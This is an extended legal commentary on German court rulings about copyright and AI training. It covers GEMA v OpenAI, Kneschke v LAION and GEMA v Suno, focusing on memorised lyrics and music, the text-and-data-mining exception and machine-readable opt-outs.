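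Haviv and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers in Israel, argue that a model that has memorised a text does not necessarily contain a copy of it, even if the text can be extracted. Standard software can open a PDF or MP3 file and reproduce its contents exactly, whereas researchers who extract texts from models often rely on prior knowledge, such as passages from the book they are looking for. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model contains information about its training data, but say that an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key contains all the information in the document and is arguably not a copy of it.

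They would therefore look for infringement in a model's outputs. Memorisation doesn't always raise a copyright problem, for example when a model repeats a telephone number. Conversely, a model's picture of a recognisable Super Mario in a new scene may infringe copyright even if it reproduces no training image. They also stress the role of users, because US courts generally require a deliberate act before holding someone directly liable for a copy.

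These distinctions are useful, but they fit many laboratory experiments better than they fit the Munich facts. GEMA's lawyers gave the chatbot titles and short questions, not passages from the lyrics, and OpenAI's own product turned the parameters into text. Apart from the errors, that is close to opening a file with its standard software. The encrypted PDF works better as an objection to the court's additional remark that a copy can exist even if only someone with special knowledge can make it perceptible.

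The argument about users is also harder to apply in Germany. Haviv and colleagues say that their legal analysis mainly concerns US law. The Munich court held that a user who merely triggers a copy with a simple prompt is not its maker, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and its models had determined the content (paragraph 277). In the court's view, the copy inside the model already existed when training ended, so it did not depend on anything a user did.

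## Whether a memorised text can be a copy made for mining

Once LG München I had found copies of the lyrics in the models, OpenAI's defence under Article 4 depended on whether it had made those copies for the purposes of mining. The court held that it had not. It relied on a 2024 article by Sesing-Wagenpfeil for the point that copies in a model serve no further analysis. It also relied on Pesch's commentary on section 44b for the wording of Article 4(1) and for the statement in paragraph 209 about memorisation that developers cannot prevent.

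Paul Keller calls the court's reasoning coherent in Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), published two days after the ruling. He sees it as distinguishing a system that abstracts information from one that retains its training data. The best-known critics mostly attack the court's earlier finding that the model contains a copy at all. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, by Frosio and Jakub Wyczik, mainly disputes that point and says less about why such a copy would count as made for mining. Several objections to the purpose test therefore come from OpenAI's pleading or from the wording of Article 4.

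### Whether training is a single act

OpenAI argued that an exception for training must cover every copy that training produces. The argument has a sound technical basis, because the training program analyses and saves "36 Grad" in the same process. Each adjustment of the parameters makes the next word of the chorus slightly more probable. The same adjustments teach the model that "Grad" often follows a number and, after enough repetitions, leave the chorus in the parameters. The court wrote at paragraph 205 that the copies had arisen "additionally" during training, but no additional operation produced them. On this argument, if the developer was allowed to make the adjustments, a court cannot afterwards divide their result into a lawful and an unlawful part.

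The wording of Article 4 does not support this conclusion, because it permits reproductions, not mining or training as such. The analysis itself never needed permission. A court must therefore examine each copy, and one process can produce several. Suppose a software company scans songbooks to count rhymes, and a wrong setting also saves every page to a server that its customers use. The same process makes both copies, but only the first has anything to do with counting rhymes.

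The critics' accounts also weaken the objection. Frosio objects to treating training as one act and separates the stored model from the training loop that produces it. Wyczik counts the copying of data while developing an algorithm as mining, but describes memorisation as an unintentional error in the later use of the model. To defend that error, he relies on a different exception, for incidental inclusion, which he would need less if Article 4 already covered the memorised lyric.

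Szpunar also divides the process when he considers which steps involve reproduction, examining training and the stages before it under one heading and "the trained model in itself" under another.

It is harder to say when the copy in the model is made. In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that an infringement is complete at the moment of copying, and that later filters or attempts to remove a text cannot undo it. In training, they argue, this moment comes when the updated parameters come to reflect the expressive value of the data. On this view, the unlawful copy already existed when training ended, so the Munich court did not split a lawful act in hindsight. The paper supports the court only on timing, however, since it assumes from the start that unlicensed training infringes copyright. It also draws mostly on US decisions.

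Nobody can identify which adjustment during training made the chorus of "36 Grad" a copy, and OpenAI could not have observed it. This is a serious objection about legal certainty, but it concerns who should bear a risk that developers cannot observe, and Article 4 contains no rule on that.

### The purpose of training and the purpose of a copy

Another objection concerns the words "for the purposes of". OpenAI trained its models to extract patterns from text. If the test is the purpose of the training, every copy made during training shares that purpose, and its later use does not matter.

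The German version of Article 4(1) gives this objection some support because it refers to reproductions "made" for the purpose of mining, which ties the purpose to the moment of copying. The court's main argument, that the copies serve no further analysis, is instead about their function after training. The critics can fairly say that the court should have concentrated on why OpenAI made the copies.

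Szpunar's framing also suits OpenAI, since he asks whether the exception covers reproductions "carried out for the purposes of LLM training". He thinks it usually does, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), within limits that include lawful access, so developers may not collect texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. But what is usually lawful in training does not settle whether the exception covers a lyric that stays in the model.

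Assessing purpose at the moment of copying does not help OpenAI either, because the copy itself must be made for mining. A by-product of mining does not meet that requirement. If the copies were unintended, as OpenAI pleaded, the memorised lyrics were such a by-product.

The older exception for temporary copies supports the same conclusion. Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive expressly includes incidental copies, but only under strict conditions. Article 4, the mining exception, does not mention them. If the legislature had wanted to permit the by-products of mining, it could have used the same term and would probably have attached similar conditions.

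Two steps in the court's reasoning are still open to criticism. First, the court described the permitted copies as preparatory, a word that does not appear in Article 4(1). A copy held in working memory during the analysis clearly serves the analysis but does not prepare for it. Second, the court read section 44b(2) as permitting only copies that are necessary for mining. The subsection refers to what mining requires in its sentence about deleting copies, not in the sentence that grants the permission. A developer could therefore argue that a copy need only be useful for mining. Even with both steps corrected, the result would be the same unless memorising a lyric helps the model to learn.

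Haviv and colleagues discuss theoretical research suggesting that some memorisation may be necessary for learning. In these studies, even a model that solves a simple task must retain some information about its training examples. If a model also had to retain the exact words of a lyric to learn, the copy would contribute to the analysis, and OpenAI would have a good argument based on the exception's wording.

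Nothing in Haviv and colleagues' account suggests that a model must retain the opening of "Männer" word for word to learn German. They point out that several of these results prove that some information remains, but not which information, and that the mathematics cannot separate protected expression from everything else. Such a need is also unlikely because memorisation is linked to repetition, and a model that has processed a chorus 300 times probably learns very little German from the next copy.

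OpenAI could also argue that the lyric itself is information, but Article 2(2) requires an analysis that aims to "generate" information, and the words of "Bochum" existed before anyone analysed them. If repeating a text were enough, scanning a book would count as mining. The argument has some support, because the definition's list of types of information is open and a user who asks how "Bochum" begins wants to be informed. GEMA even complained that OpenAI's slogan "Get answers" leads people to expect a knowledge database.

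Frosio accuses the court of reading the law too literally. He would favour the interpretation that brings the most innovation, access and new creative work while limiting copying that replaces the original. In his view, the court harmed European AI to protect a marginal market for lyrics that anyone can find online. This is a policy argument that depends on his estimate of the harm. It also returns to the distinction the court drew, because his own example of substitution is a system that supplies whole lyrics on request.

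### Keeping a finished model

Article 4(2) allows copies to remain for as long as mining requires, and OpenAI argued that any copies in its models last only as long as the models operate. This argument is difficult because Article 4(2) applies only to reproductions "made pursuant to paragraph 1", meaning copies that were lawful from the start. It therefore does not cover a copy of a lyric that fails the purpose test in Article 4(1).

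If a higher court accepted OpenAI's broad reading of purpose, however, it would have to decide when mining ends. Developers save a model's parameters during training so that they can resume after an interruption. They need the saved file to continue the analysis, so Article 4(2) would allow them to keep it, including any lyric it contains. OpenAI told the court that it repeatedly adjusts its models after the initial training, which could lengthen the period of mining.

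The rule could even cover a finished model in an unusual case. A research team might train a model on song lyrics to measure which ones it memorises and after how many repetitions. The team would then be analysing the memorised lyrics themselves, and would need to keep the model until it finished measuring. The rule would apply because of how the team uses the model, and it would not entitle the team to offer the lyrics to the public.

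A commercial chatbot, by contrast, has no use for "Atemlos" when it processes a request for a recipe. OpenAI might rely on Stieper's view that the information gained by mining can include what people learn from a model's output. Mining would then continue while the chatbot is in use. Even so, the chatbot needs the general patterns in its parameters, not the memorised text. If commercial operation always counted as mining, the duty to delete copies would never apply while a product stayed in use.

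That duty causes a further problem, because OpenAI said a model cannot unlearn a particular text. Frosio is more optimistic and describes a fast-growing literature on methods for removing texts from models. If OpenAI is right, a developer can delete a memorised lyric only by deleting the whole model. The legislature evidently had separate files in mind when it wrote the rule. One can conclude either that the rule fits models badly or that the legislature did not mean to permit copies that nobody can delete.

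According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, an expert group of the Danish Ministry of Culture noted that the text-and-data-mining exceptions were never designed for large-scale, irreversible memorisation, and that lasting storage in a model's parameters may fall outside lawful mining. This supports the Munich ruling, although the group stressed how long the copy lasts rather than its purpose.

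### What paragraph 209 leaves of the exception

The most serious objection to paragraph 209 is that the exception might almost never apply to training in practice if no developer can prevent memorisation completely.

GEMA estimated that memorisation affects at least 1% of training data (paragraph 70), though the court did not adopt that figure. If a model were trained on one million protected texts, all lawfully accessible and without opt-outs, and 1% of the data meant 1% of the texts, then by that estimate the model would contain memorised copies of at least 10,000 of them.

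The estimate is at least physically possible. As plain text, 10,000 lyrics of 2,000 characters each would take up only about 20 megabytes. Wyczik cites research that puts a language model's capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, though he infers from this that models cannot store whole works word for word.

Paragraph 209 can be read to mean that the exception fails only for the memorised works or, more broadly, that it fails for the entire training run.

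| Result of training on one million texts | Texts outside the exception, narrower reading | Texts outside the exception, broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorises 1% of the texts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The model memorises one text | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| The model memorises no text | 0 | 0 |

On the broader reading, GEMA's percentage makes no difference, because a single memorised text is enough. Suppose that the model is equally likely to memorise each text, and that memorising one does not affect the chance of memorising another. For a 99% chance that the model memorises none of the million texts, the developer would have to reduce the probability for each to about one in 100 million. That is a million times lower than GEMA's figure, and commercial developers use far larger corpora. The objection therefore succeeds against the broader reading, which would leave the exception with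 hardly any role in training large language models.

The court's other findings count against that broader reading. Analysis alone does not infringe copyright, so without the exception, only the copies could be unlawful. The 990,000 texts that the model did not memorise exist only as copies in the corpus and, briefly, in working memory. Those copies served the analysis, and paragraph 195 permits them. On the broader reading, a copy of one song would lose its lawful purpose because the model had memorised a different song. Article 4 gives no basis for that link, and its conditions on lawful access and opt-outs also apply to each work separately.

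Paragraph 209 still gives the broader reading some support, because it is not limited to memorised works. The court's reference there to a possible paid exception for such training also suggests that it meant training as a whole. Keller concludes from the judgment that training is permissible as long as it does not result in the memorisation of protected works. That summary fits either reading, because it leaves open what happens to the other works when a model has memorised some.

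US scholarship offers a parallel to the narrower reading. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that courts applying current US law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. On that test, a model can be a copy of "Atemlos" without being a copy of every other song in its corpus. This test could also reduce the figure of 10,000, because some memorised texts are difficult to extract. The Munich court, by contrast, was prepared to count even a text that only a specialist could retrieve.

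The number of works might be smaller still, because the same lyric can appear in the corpus many times. If each memorised lyric appeared on 100 pages, the 10,000 texts would represent only 100 songs. A developer could find many of these songs by searching its corpus for duplicates before training. GEMA's percentage does not show how often this would work, because it does not separate repeated texts from those that appear only once.

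Even on the narrower reading, a developer does not know in advance exactly which texts its model will memorise. Keller hopes developers will be able to show that their models do not store protected works, but doubts that their proof will satisfy lawyers. He expects the industry will need a shared minimum threshold for memorisation that allows trivial amounts. He thinks 15 words that many people could have learned by heart as teenagers do not justify applying copyright in full.

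Such a threshold would make the exception easier to use, but Article 4 has none. The reproduction right covers parts of works, and Frosio notes that under the Court of Justice's case law even 11 words can be enough if they express the author's own creation. A court could consider a passage's length when deciding whether copyright protects it, but a general allowance for small amounts of memorisation would probably need legislation.

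The two readings also differ less in practice if OpenAI is right that developers cannot remove a single text from a trained model. On the narrower reading, the owner of one of the 990,000 other texts has no claim, but the owner of a memorised song can ask a court to prohibit the copy in the model. The developer may then have to withdraw or retrain the whole model. Whether an order about a few songs should have that effect depends on proportionality and policy, not on the words "for the purposes of text and data mining".

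## Whether GEMA had opted out, which the court left open

A valid opt-out removes a work from the general mining exception. LG München I summarised the arguments about GEMA's opt-out at paragraphs 56 and 100 but did not decide whether it was valid. In the court's view, the exception never covered the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models, so OpenAI needed GEMA's permission for those copies either way.

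The question could become decisive on appeal. If the higher court finds that the models contain copies of the lyrics but accepts OpenAI's view that the exception covers every copy made in training, OpenAI would still lose this defence for any lyric for which GEMA had validly reserved its rights.

The opt-out matters for the training corpus even on the Munich court's reading. Section 44b permits corpus copies only if no valid reservation exists and the developer has lawful access, which also became an issue in GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno. If GEMA had validly reserved "Atemlos" before OpenAI copied it, the copying itself would infringe copyright, and GEMA would not have to show that the model had memorised anything. However, GEMA did not sue over the corpus, and German law would apply only to copies made in Germany.

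### How GEMA tried to reserve its repertoire

At its members' meeting of 15 to 17 May 2022, GEMA changed the standard contract under which songwriters and publishers entrust their rights to it. The change was meant to let GEMA declare reservations under section 44b on their behalf. GEMA also put a reservation for its whole repertoire on its website. Since 2024 this notice has been in the imprint, the page that identifies a website's operator. GEMA's 2023 terms for using music on the internet require its licensees to declare a reservation too. In its letter of December 2023, GEMA pointed out the website notice to OpenAI's parent company.

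OpenAI replied that GEMA had no authority to make the reservation, and that the imprint notice dated only from 2024 and was not machine-readable. The authority objection looks weak for the period after May 2022, though the court did not examine whether the new clause bound all the lyricists concerned. The court based GEMA's right to sue on the special agreements of late 2024, which came too late to support earlier reservations.

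The objection about timing is stronger. The exception applies to each act of copying, so a reservation must exist when the developer makes the copy. OpenAI released model 4 in March 2023, so neither the letter nor the imprint notice could affect the copies it had made to train that model. GEMA's earlier website notice may have been in time, but the judgment gives no exact date for it. Model 4o followed in May 2024, and the judgment does not record when OpenAI collected the data for it. The objection fails for anything OpenAI collected after a reservation was in place.

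The letter told OpenAI plainly what GEMA wanted, but section 44b(3) also requires the reservation to be machine-readable for works accessible online. Recital 18 of the 2019 Directive allows other means, such as a unilateral declaration, only for content that is not publicly available online. GEMA could argue that the lyrics belong in that category because, on its account, the rightsholders had never agreed to free online publication. The German wording makes this argument difficult because it refers to works accessible online and doesn't specify who must have put them there.

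### Robots.txt and the Common Crawl crawler

On the opt-out, OpenAI relied on robots.txt files, which it said it had taken into account when it built its dataset (paragraph 85). It told the court that each of the nine lyrics came from a page that did not use such a file to bar CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler (paragraph 86). OpenAI argued that robots.txt is a valid way to reserve rights and the recognised market standard.

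GEMA called robots.txt unsuitable as a general solution. A website operator can use the file to exclude directories, subdirectories or web addresses that contain certain characters, but not to identify a particular work or specify types of use or licence terms. For example, an operator whose site has both GEMA songs and old folk songs can keep a crawler out of a folder, but cannot state in the file that only the GEMA songs are reserved. The operator can set different rules for each named crawler, such as admitting a search engine's and barring an AI developer's, but cannot specify how an admitted crawler may use the texts.

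Both sides are partly right. Robots.txt can be a valid way to opt out, but it is not the only one, because neither the directive nor the German Act prescribes a format. A missing robots.txt file therefore does not prove that nobody reserved rights in the work. But the shortcomings of robots.txt do not make a sentence in GEMA's imprint machine-readable.

OpenAI's evidence about the files' instructions for CCBot also leaves open whether a site operator declared a reservation against AI training elsewhere on the site. Admitting CCBot allowed Common Crawl to make the first copy of a page, but OpenAI made another when it took over the data, and both copies need a legal basis.

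### One lyric on many websites

Both sides assumed that OpenAI had to prove that there was no valid reservation. This follows the usual rule that a party relying on an exception must show that its conditions are met. The two sides disagreed about how much OpenAI had to show.

GEMA demanded proof for every source from which OpenAI had taken the nine lyrics, because each use of a source is a separate act of copying. OpenAI considered its statement about robots.txt sufficient and said that nobody could reasonably expect it to list all the sources. It also argued that GEMA could not claim ignorance of whether the crawlers obeyed the robots.txt files, because GEMA, as a collecting society, had to supervise its licensees and was itself responsible for clearing up any doubts about Common Crawl.

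GEMA's demand is particularly strong for memorised texts. Because memorisation is linked to repetition, a lyric the chatbot can reproduce probably came from many pages, and one page without a reservation justifies, at most, the copy made from that page. OpenAI is also better placed to investigate, because GEMA has no access to the corpus. OpenAI could search it for the chorus of "Atemlos" and check the addresses of the matching pages, if it had kept them. The lawsuit concerned nine known songs, so OpenAI would not have to take on the huge task of listing the sources of every text in a web-scale dataset.

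GEMA's evidence was incomplete too. Its screenshots showed reservations on most, but not all, of the websites that OpenAI had named. Screenshots also show what a human visitor sees, which does not by itself establish that a crawler could recognise the notice.

A more basic problem is whether a reservation covers the work wherever it appears or only the copy it is attached to. If "Atemlos" appears on three pages and the reservation on one of them is certainly valid, it is unclear whether that reservation also covers the copies on the other two.

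| Page with the lyric | If each page counts separately | If one reservation covers the work everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed site that bars crawlers in robots.txt | Reserved | Reserved |
| Licensed site with a notice in ordinary language | Reserved only if the notice is machine-readable | Reserved |
| Fan page without any notice | Not reserved | Reserved |

The wording of Article 4(3) favours the last column, because it refers to reserving the use of works, not of web pages. That reading would also protect a lyricist whose text a fan has posted, since the lyricist cannot edit the fan's robots.txt file. But a program that collects the fan page need not visit GEMA's website. Even if it did, a general notice about GEMA's repertoire would not show whether the repertoire includes this particular lyric. Requiring the notice to be machine-readable would then achieve little, because software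 could find it but not match it to the work. Unless rightsholders have a way to label individual works, counting each page separately is easier to apply but leaves them unprotected against the mining of copies they do not control.

### *Kneschke v LAION* in the Hamburg courts

In the leading German case on the opt-out, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION over its dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset contains links to pictures on the internet and descriptions of them, but not the pictures themselves. To build it, LAION took web addresses and descriptions from an existing US dataset, downloaded the pictures in the second half of 2021 and used software to check whether each picture matched its description, discarding pairs that did not match well enough. One of the pictures it downloaded was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a picture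 agency's website.

The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content, including for downloading, indexing and scraping. The notice had been on the site since at least January 2021, before section 44b came into force that June. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, it also appeared in the website's source code.

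The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION had copied the photograph and could not rely on the exception for temporary copies. The copy was not transient, because LAION had deliberately programmed any deletion, and not incidental, because LAION had downloaded the picture specifically to analyse it.

The court regarded the download as a copy made for mining, because checking whether a picture fits its description produces information about a correlation, one of the examples in section 44b(1). This reasoning covers the check that LAION ran while building its dataset, but the court expressly left open whether AI training as a whole is mining. It doubted the distinction between information and expression that Dornis and Stober rely on.

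The court in the LAION case nevertheless avoided basing its decision on section 44b, because it thought the agency might have opted out effectively. The judges were inclined to treat a notice in ordinary language as machine-readable if software can understand it. They pointed to the AI Act, under which developers are expected to use state-of-the-art technology to identify opt-outs. They also thought it contradictory to let developers build software that understands language but excuse them from using such software to read a reservation. A Dutch case note, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), classifies the court's remarks on reservations declared by a licensee as obiter, meaning they were not needed for the result. LAION won because the court applied the research exception, which has no opt-out.

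### The appeal decision

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, a month after the Munich ruling. It was more favourable to LAION on the general exception. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the court relied on section 44b as well as section 60d.

The appeal judges agreed that comparing a picture with its description is mining. They considered it irrelevant whether the later training of generative models also meets the definition, because the comparison was already a complete analysis. Their reasoning supports treating dataset-building as mining if the builder analyses the works in the process. It less clearly covers a developer who only collects lyrics and stores them for later training. The Munich court covered that situation more directly by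 permitting copies that prepare for a later analysis.

The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht treated the agency's opt-out as Kneschke's because he used the agency to exploit his pictures, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). CMS adds that the notice covered the download in substance, but it failed because it was not machine-readable.

The date was decisive because Kneschke had not shown that a reservation in ordinary language was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph. This reasoning appears in a Federal Court of Justice press release, which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, published in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The regional court's argument about advanced language software is weaker for 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. But under the appeal court's approach,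 the same reservation may be ineffective against a crawler in 2021 and effective against one several years later.

The appeal judges thus expected the photographer to show that the notice was machine-readable, while both sides in Munich expected OpenAI to show that no valid reservation existed. The two positions are compatible if the developer must address whether its sources carried reservations and the rightsholder must prove that a particular notice met the required form. No court has yet stated such a rule. It would require rightsholders to find evidence of what crawlers could interpret years earlier.

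The court also upheld LAION's defence under the research exception. It regarded building the dataset as applied research because the process was methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge. Commercial developers could also use the free dataset, but no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. The court found that the three-step test did not change the result, because there was no undue harm to Kneschke's interests.

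### The further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal because no top court had ruled on the relationship between copyright and AI training. heise online's *AI Training* explains that such an appeal examines whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reopen all the facts. Preiss (2025) reported on 22 December, in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals to top German court*, that Kneschke had confirmed his appeal.

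The Federal Court of Justice heard the case, I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. AFP reported in *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case was only about creating the dataset, whether or not anyone later used it for training.

Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not carried out mining, because mining requires evaluating large amounts of data and each check involved only one picture and one text. LAION's lawyer called the check a model example of mining. The German text supports LAION, since section 44b(1) expressly includes the analysis of a single work. Recital 8 of the directive describes mining as a way to process large amounts of information, but LAION made its comparison billions of times. If each comparison were treated in isolation, many large analyses that process one item after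 another would not count as mining.

Koch also explained that the court must refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, which would considerably delay a final decision. Zeitgeistish's online article *Fotos für KI-Training* (23 November 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date the Federal Court of Justice will announce its decision. A preliminary reference remains possible.

### What the Hamburg test would mean for GEMA

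The Hamburg appeal decision weakens OpenAI's argument that GEMA could not opt out for the lyricists. If an agency's notice counts as the photographer's own, a notice by a collecting society that holds the lyricist's rights should count too. So should a reservation that a licensed lyrics site declares because GEMA's terms require it.

On the form of an opt-out, the decision helps OpenAI for older data, because a website notice in ordinary language would probably not have reserved rights in lyrics that a crawler collected in 2021. The explanatory memorandum to the German act allows a reservation to appear in a website's imprint as long as it is machine-readable there. For data collected after 2024, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that no machine could understand such a notice, since by then it was selling software that could read the page and explain what it meant.

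OpenAI could argue that its crawler cannot reasonably run a language model on the terms of every website. This objection has some weight, because crawlers visit billions of pages and legal notices are often ambiguous. But recital 18 lists terms and conditions as a machine-readable means, and website operators normally write them in ordinary language. A test that accepted only codes such as those in robots.txt would leave that part of the recital with little effect. OpenAI's better argument is that software can read GEMA's imprint and still be unable to connect it to a lyric on someone else's site.

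### The Commission's work on opt-out protocols

Agreed technical standards would spare courts much of this argument. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, commits its signatories, including OpenAI, to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other appropriate machine-readable protocols. The code is voluntary, and it does not make robots.txt the only valid way to opt out under copyright law.

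On 1 December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on which other protocols developers should recognise. It planned to use the responses to draw up a list of generally agreed solutions, which it would review periodically. The wider review of the 2019 Directive is still under way, and it could lead the Commission to propose changes to the opt-out rule itself.

With a recognised protocol, the operator of a licensed lyrics site could add a signal that crawlers have to obey. That would not necessarily help Kristina Bach if a fan posted the words of "Atemlos" without the signal. To detect such copies, developers would need to recognise the lyric itself, for instance by comparing the texts they collect with a register of reserved works.

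## The Suno judgment, the Munich appeal and the Court of Justice

On 31 July 2026, less than nine months after ruling against OpenAI, the same chamber of the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a US company whose service generates songs from written instructions (LG München I, 2026). *GEMA v Suno* (42 O 763/25) repeats long passages of the chamber's earlier reasoning, so it adds little independent support for that reasoning. But the judges also applied their reading of the mining exception to music and to a different kind of model, added a finding on lawful access and, under US law, prohibited the act of copying for training.

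### Six songs and a music generator

GEMA sued over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)". "Atemlos" had also been part of the OpenAI case, but this time GEMA's claim concerned only the music.

Versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator combine a transformer with a diffusion model, which learns to recover a signal by removing noise step by step. Suno trained them in the United States on millions of complete recordings. In this kind of training, software cuts the audio into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and encodes features such as volume and timbre as tokens, deliberately dropping detail. Both sides agreed that the six songs were in the training data.

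GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, such as "Schlager" (German pop) for "Atemlos". They did not specify melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 4 to 14 times for each of the other songs, then gave the court one output per song. GEMA said it had picked the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly.

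### How the court found the music in the model

Suno argued that the lyrics had largely dictated the result, because the number and stress of syllables determine a song's rhythm and the outline of its melody. The court disagreed (paragraphs 253 to 255). Words influence where the musical stresses fall, but the same text can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track, and it contains no pitches or chords. The "Atemlos" output nevertheless had the original's key and tempo, all four of its sections and an almost identical chorus melody.

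Suno's description of its model helped GEMA. The company had pleaded that a training set can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the link the model learns between the song's lyrics and its key or rhythm. If a user enters lyrics that are rare in the rest of the data, the output will mostly have similar musical features. The court cited this explanation when it discussed repetition as a cause of memorisation (paragraph 246). It also relied on a 2025 study in which Roh and other researchers gave Suno's model nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound and rhymes of real songs. The model produced music very close to the originals.

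The objection to the repeated prompting is stronger. The court answered that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but choosing the best of 176 outputs can make a rare result look typical. This selection does not explain the match, however, because 176 attempts to set a text to music would be very unlikely to reproduce a whole composition by accident, and Suno did not attribute the match to chance.

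Suno also said that its parameters lacked the capacity to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because only the six songs mattered. Even 0.1% of a million equally long recordings would be 1,000 songs.

In the OpenAI ruling, the court had said that the models took over the lyrics completely, although for some songs the evidence was a single chorus or verse. It explained in paragraph 243 of the Suno judgment that training must have transferred at least part of the work's content, and not merely patterns and correlations, but that completeness does not refer to how much of the work the model retains or how exactly. This reading fits the evidence in both cases better, but the line between content and patterns is harder to draw in music, where a style largely consists of patterns. For the outputs, the court asked whether an average listener would recognise original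 elements of the song, and it found such elements in all six.

As in the OpenAI case, the court concluded that the memorised works were copies in the legal sense. German law applied to them because Suno had stored the models on servers in Germany to give users there faster responses. Suno later said it no longer kept model weights in Germany. The court disregarded this because Suno had raised it too late, and added that the statement would not have removed the risk of repetition without a binding undertaking to stop.

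### Suno's arguments on the mining exception

The court again held that section 44b covers copies made to build a corpus but not copies of works that remain in the model. It could now cite the Hamburg appeal decision in the LAION case for applying the exception to AI training. That decision only partly supports this, because the Hamburg judges had left open whether training a generative model is text and data mining.

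Suno argued for a wider exception by citing the explanatory memorandum to a German act of 2017, which in its view showed that lawmakers wanted to permit every copy that accompanies mining. The court replied that the act had dealt only with mining for research, and asked why a national memorandum should determine the meaning of an EU directive. Yet ten paragraphs earlier, the court had itself used a German memorandum to show that the exception extends to machine learning. That memorandum was later and accompanied the act implementing the 2019 Directive, but neither memorandum can bind the Court of Justice.

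Suno also relied on the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suno argued that these duties made sense only if companies could market models without licences for all their training data, and that a provider who fulfilled them had done everything copyright law required. The court rejected this at paragraphs 300 to 303. The AI Act refers to the opt-out in the copyright directive but does not define the exception's scope, and the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The EU's code of practice for these models states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

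This answer does not rebut the argument that the AI Act presupposes an exception for training, but the court accepts that argument anyway. Suno also needed to show that transparency can replace permission, and nothing in the provisions the court discussed supports that.

The court also repeated, almost word for word, its statement that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. It did not limit this statement to the works a model actually memorises. It added, at paragraph 305, that EU and German law do not allow any business model in which a company uses other people's property free of charge for its own profit. This is too broad, because section 44b lets commercial companies copy works for mining without paying, and the court had just confirmed that they may do so when building a corpus. The remark strengthens the reading that one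 memorised text could take the whole training run outside the exception, but the court's order under German law is still limited to the six works.

### Recordings taken from YouTube

The court refused Suno the exception for a second reason that had played no part in the OpenAI ruling. Suno had obtained the songs from YouTube with stream-ripping software, which saves streamed music as a file. To do this, it bypassed the rolling cipher, a measure YouTube uses to try to prevent stream ripping. Each recording has a visible address for the page where people can play it and a hidden address for the file. YouTube generates the hidden address with a frequently changing algorithm.

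Section 44b requires lawful access, and the court held at paragraphs 308 to 310 that anyone who unlawfully overcomes a barrier to a work does not have it. YouTube let people listen to the songs, but the cipher was there to stop them from downloading the files. It did not matter that Suno got around the cipher, because the law would not need to protect a barrier that nobody could break.

Suno had argued under US law that the cipher controlled copying, not access. That distinction deserves more attention than the court gave it. Anyone could listen to "Rasputin" on YouTube, and recital 18 of the directive gives works available to the public online as an example of lawful access. Mining requires a copy, so users of the exception normally do more than listen. The court in effect distinguished access to a stream from access to a file. This is defensible, since otherwise any subscriber to a streaming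 service could break its copy protection and rely on the mining exception, but the wording of Article 4 does not require it.

The finding on lawful access makes Suno's position harder than OpenAI's. Even if a higher court decided that Article 4 covers memorised works, Suno would still have to overturn that finding. In the OpenAI case, the dispute over access was about whether rightsholders had agreed to the lyrics appearing online, not whether OpenAI had broken a technical barrier.

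The parties also argued about opt-outs, with GEMA relying on its own website notice and on YouTube's robots.txt file, terms of use and rolling cipher. Suno replied that YouTube could not reserve rights it did not own, and that an instruction GEMA relied on was missing from the robots.txt file until at least June 2025, about a year after Suno had finished collecting the songs. As in the OpenAI case, the court did not have to decide the issue.

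### Why a German court banned training in the United States

GEMA had not challenged the building of OpenAI's corpus. In October 2025 it extended its claim against Suno to the copies Suno had made for training, all of them in the US.

The court first had to decide whether it had jurisdiction. Section 131(2) of the German Collecting Societies Act lets a collecting society bring several claims against the same infringer in one court. Lawmakers originally had in mind an event organiser who infringes copyright in one town after another. The court extended the rule to infringements abroad, noting that GEMA is based in Germany, mainly represents German authors and had brought closely connected claims. The rule is reserved for collecting societies, so an individual songwriter could not use it.

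The court then applied US law, because GEMA sought protection for US territory. It found that Suno had reproduced the songs by downloading them, converting them to other formats and making backups. GEMA's claim under US law did not include the copies in the model's parameters.

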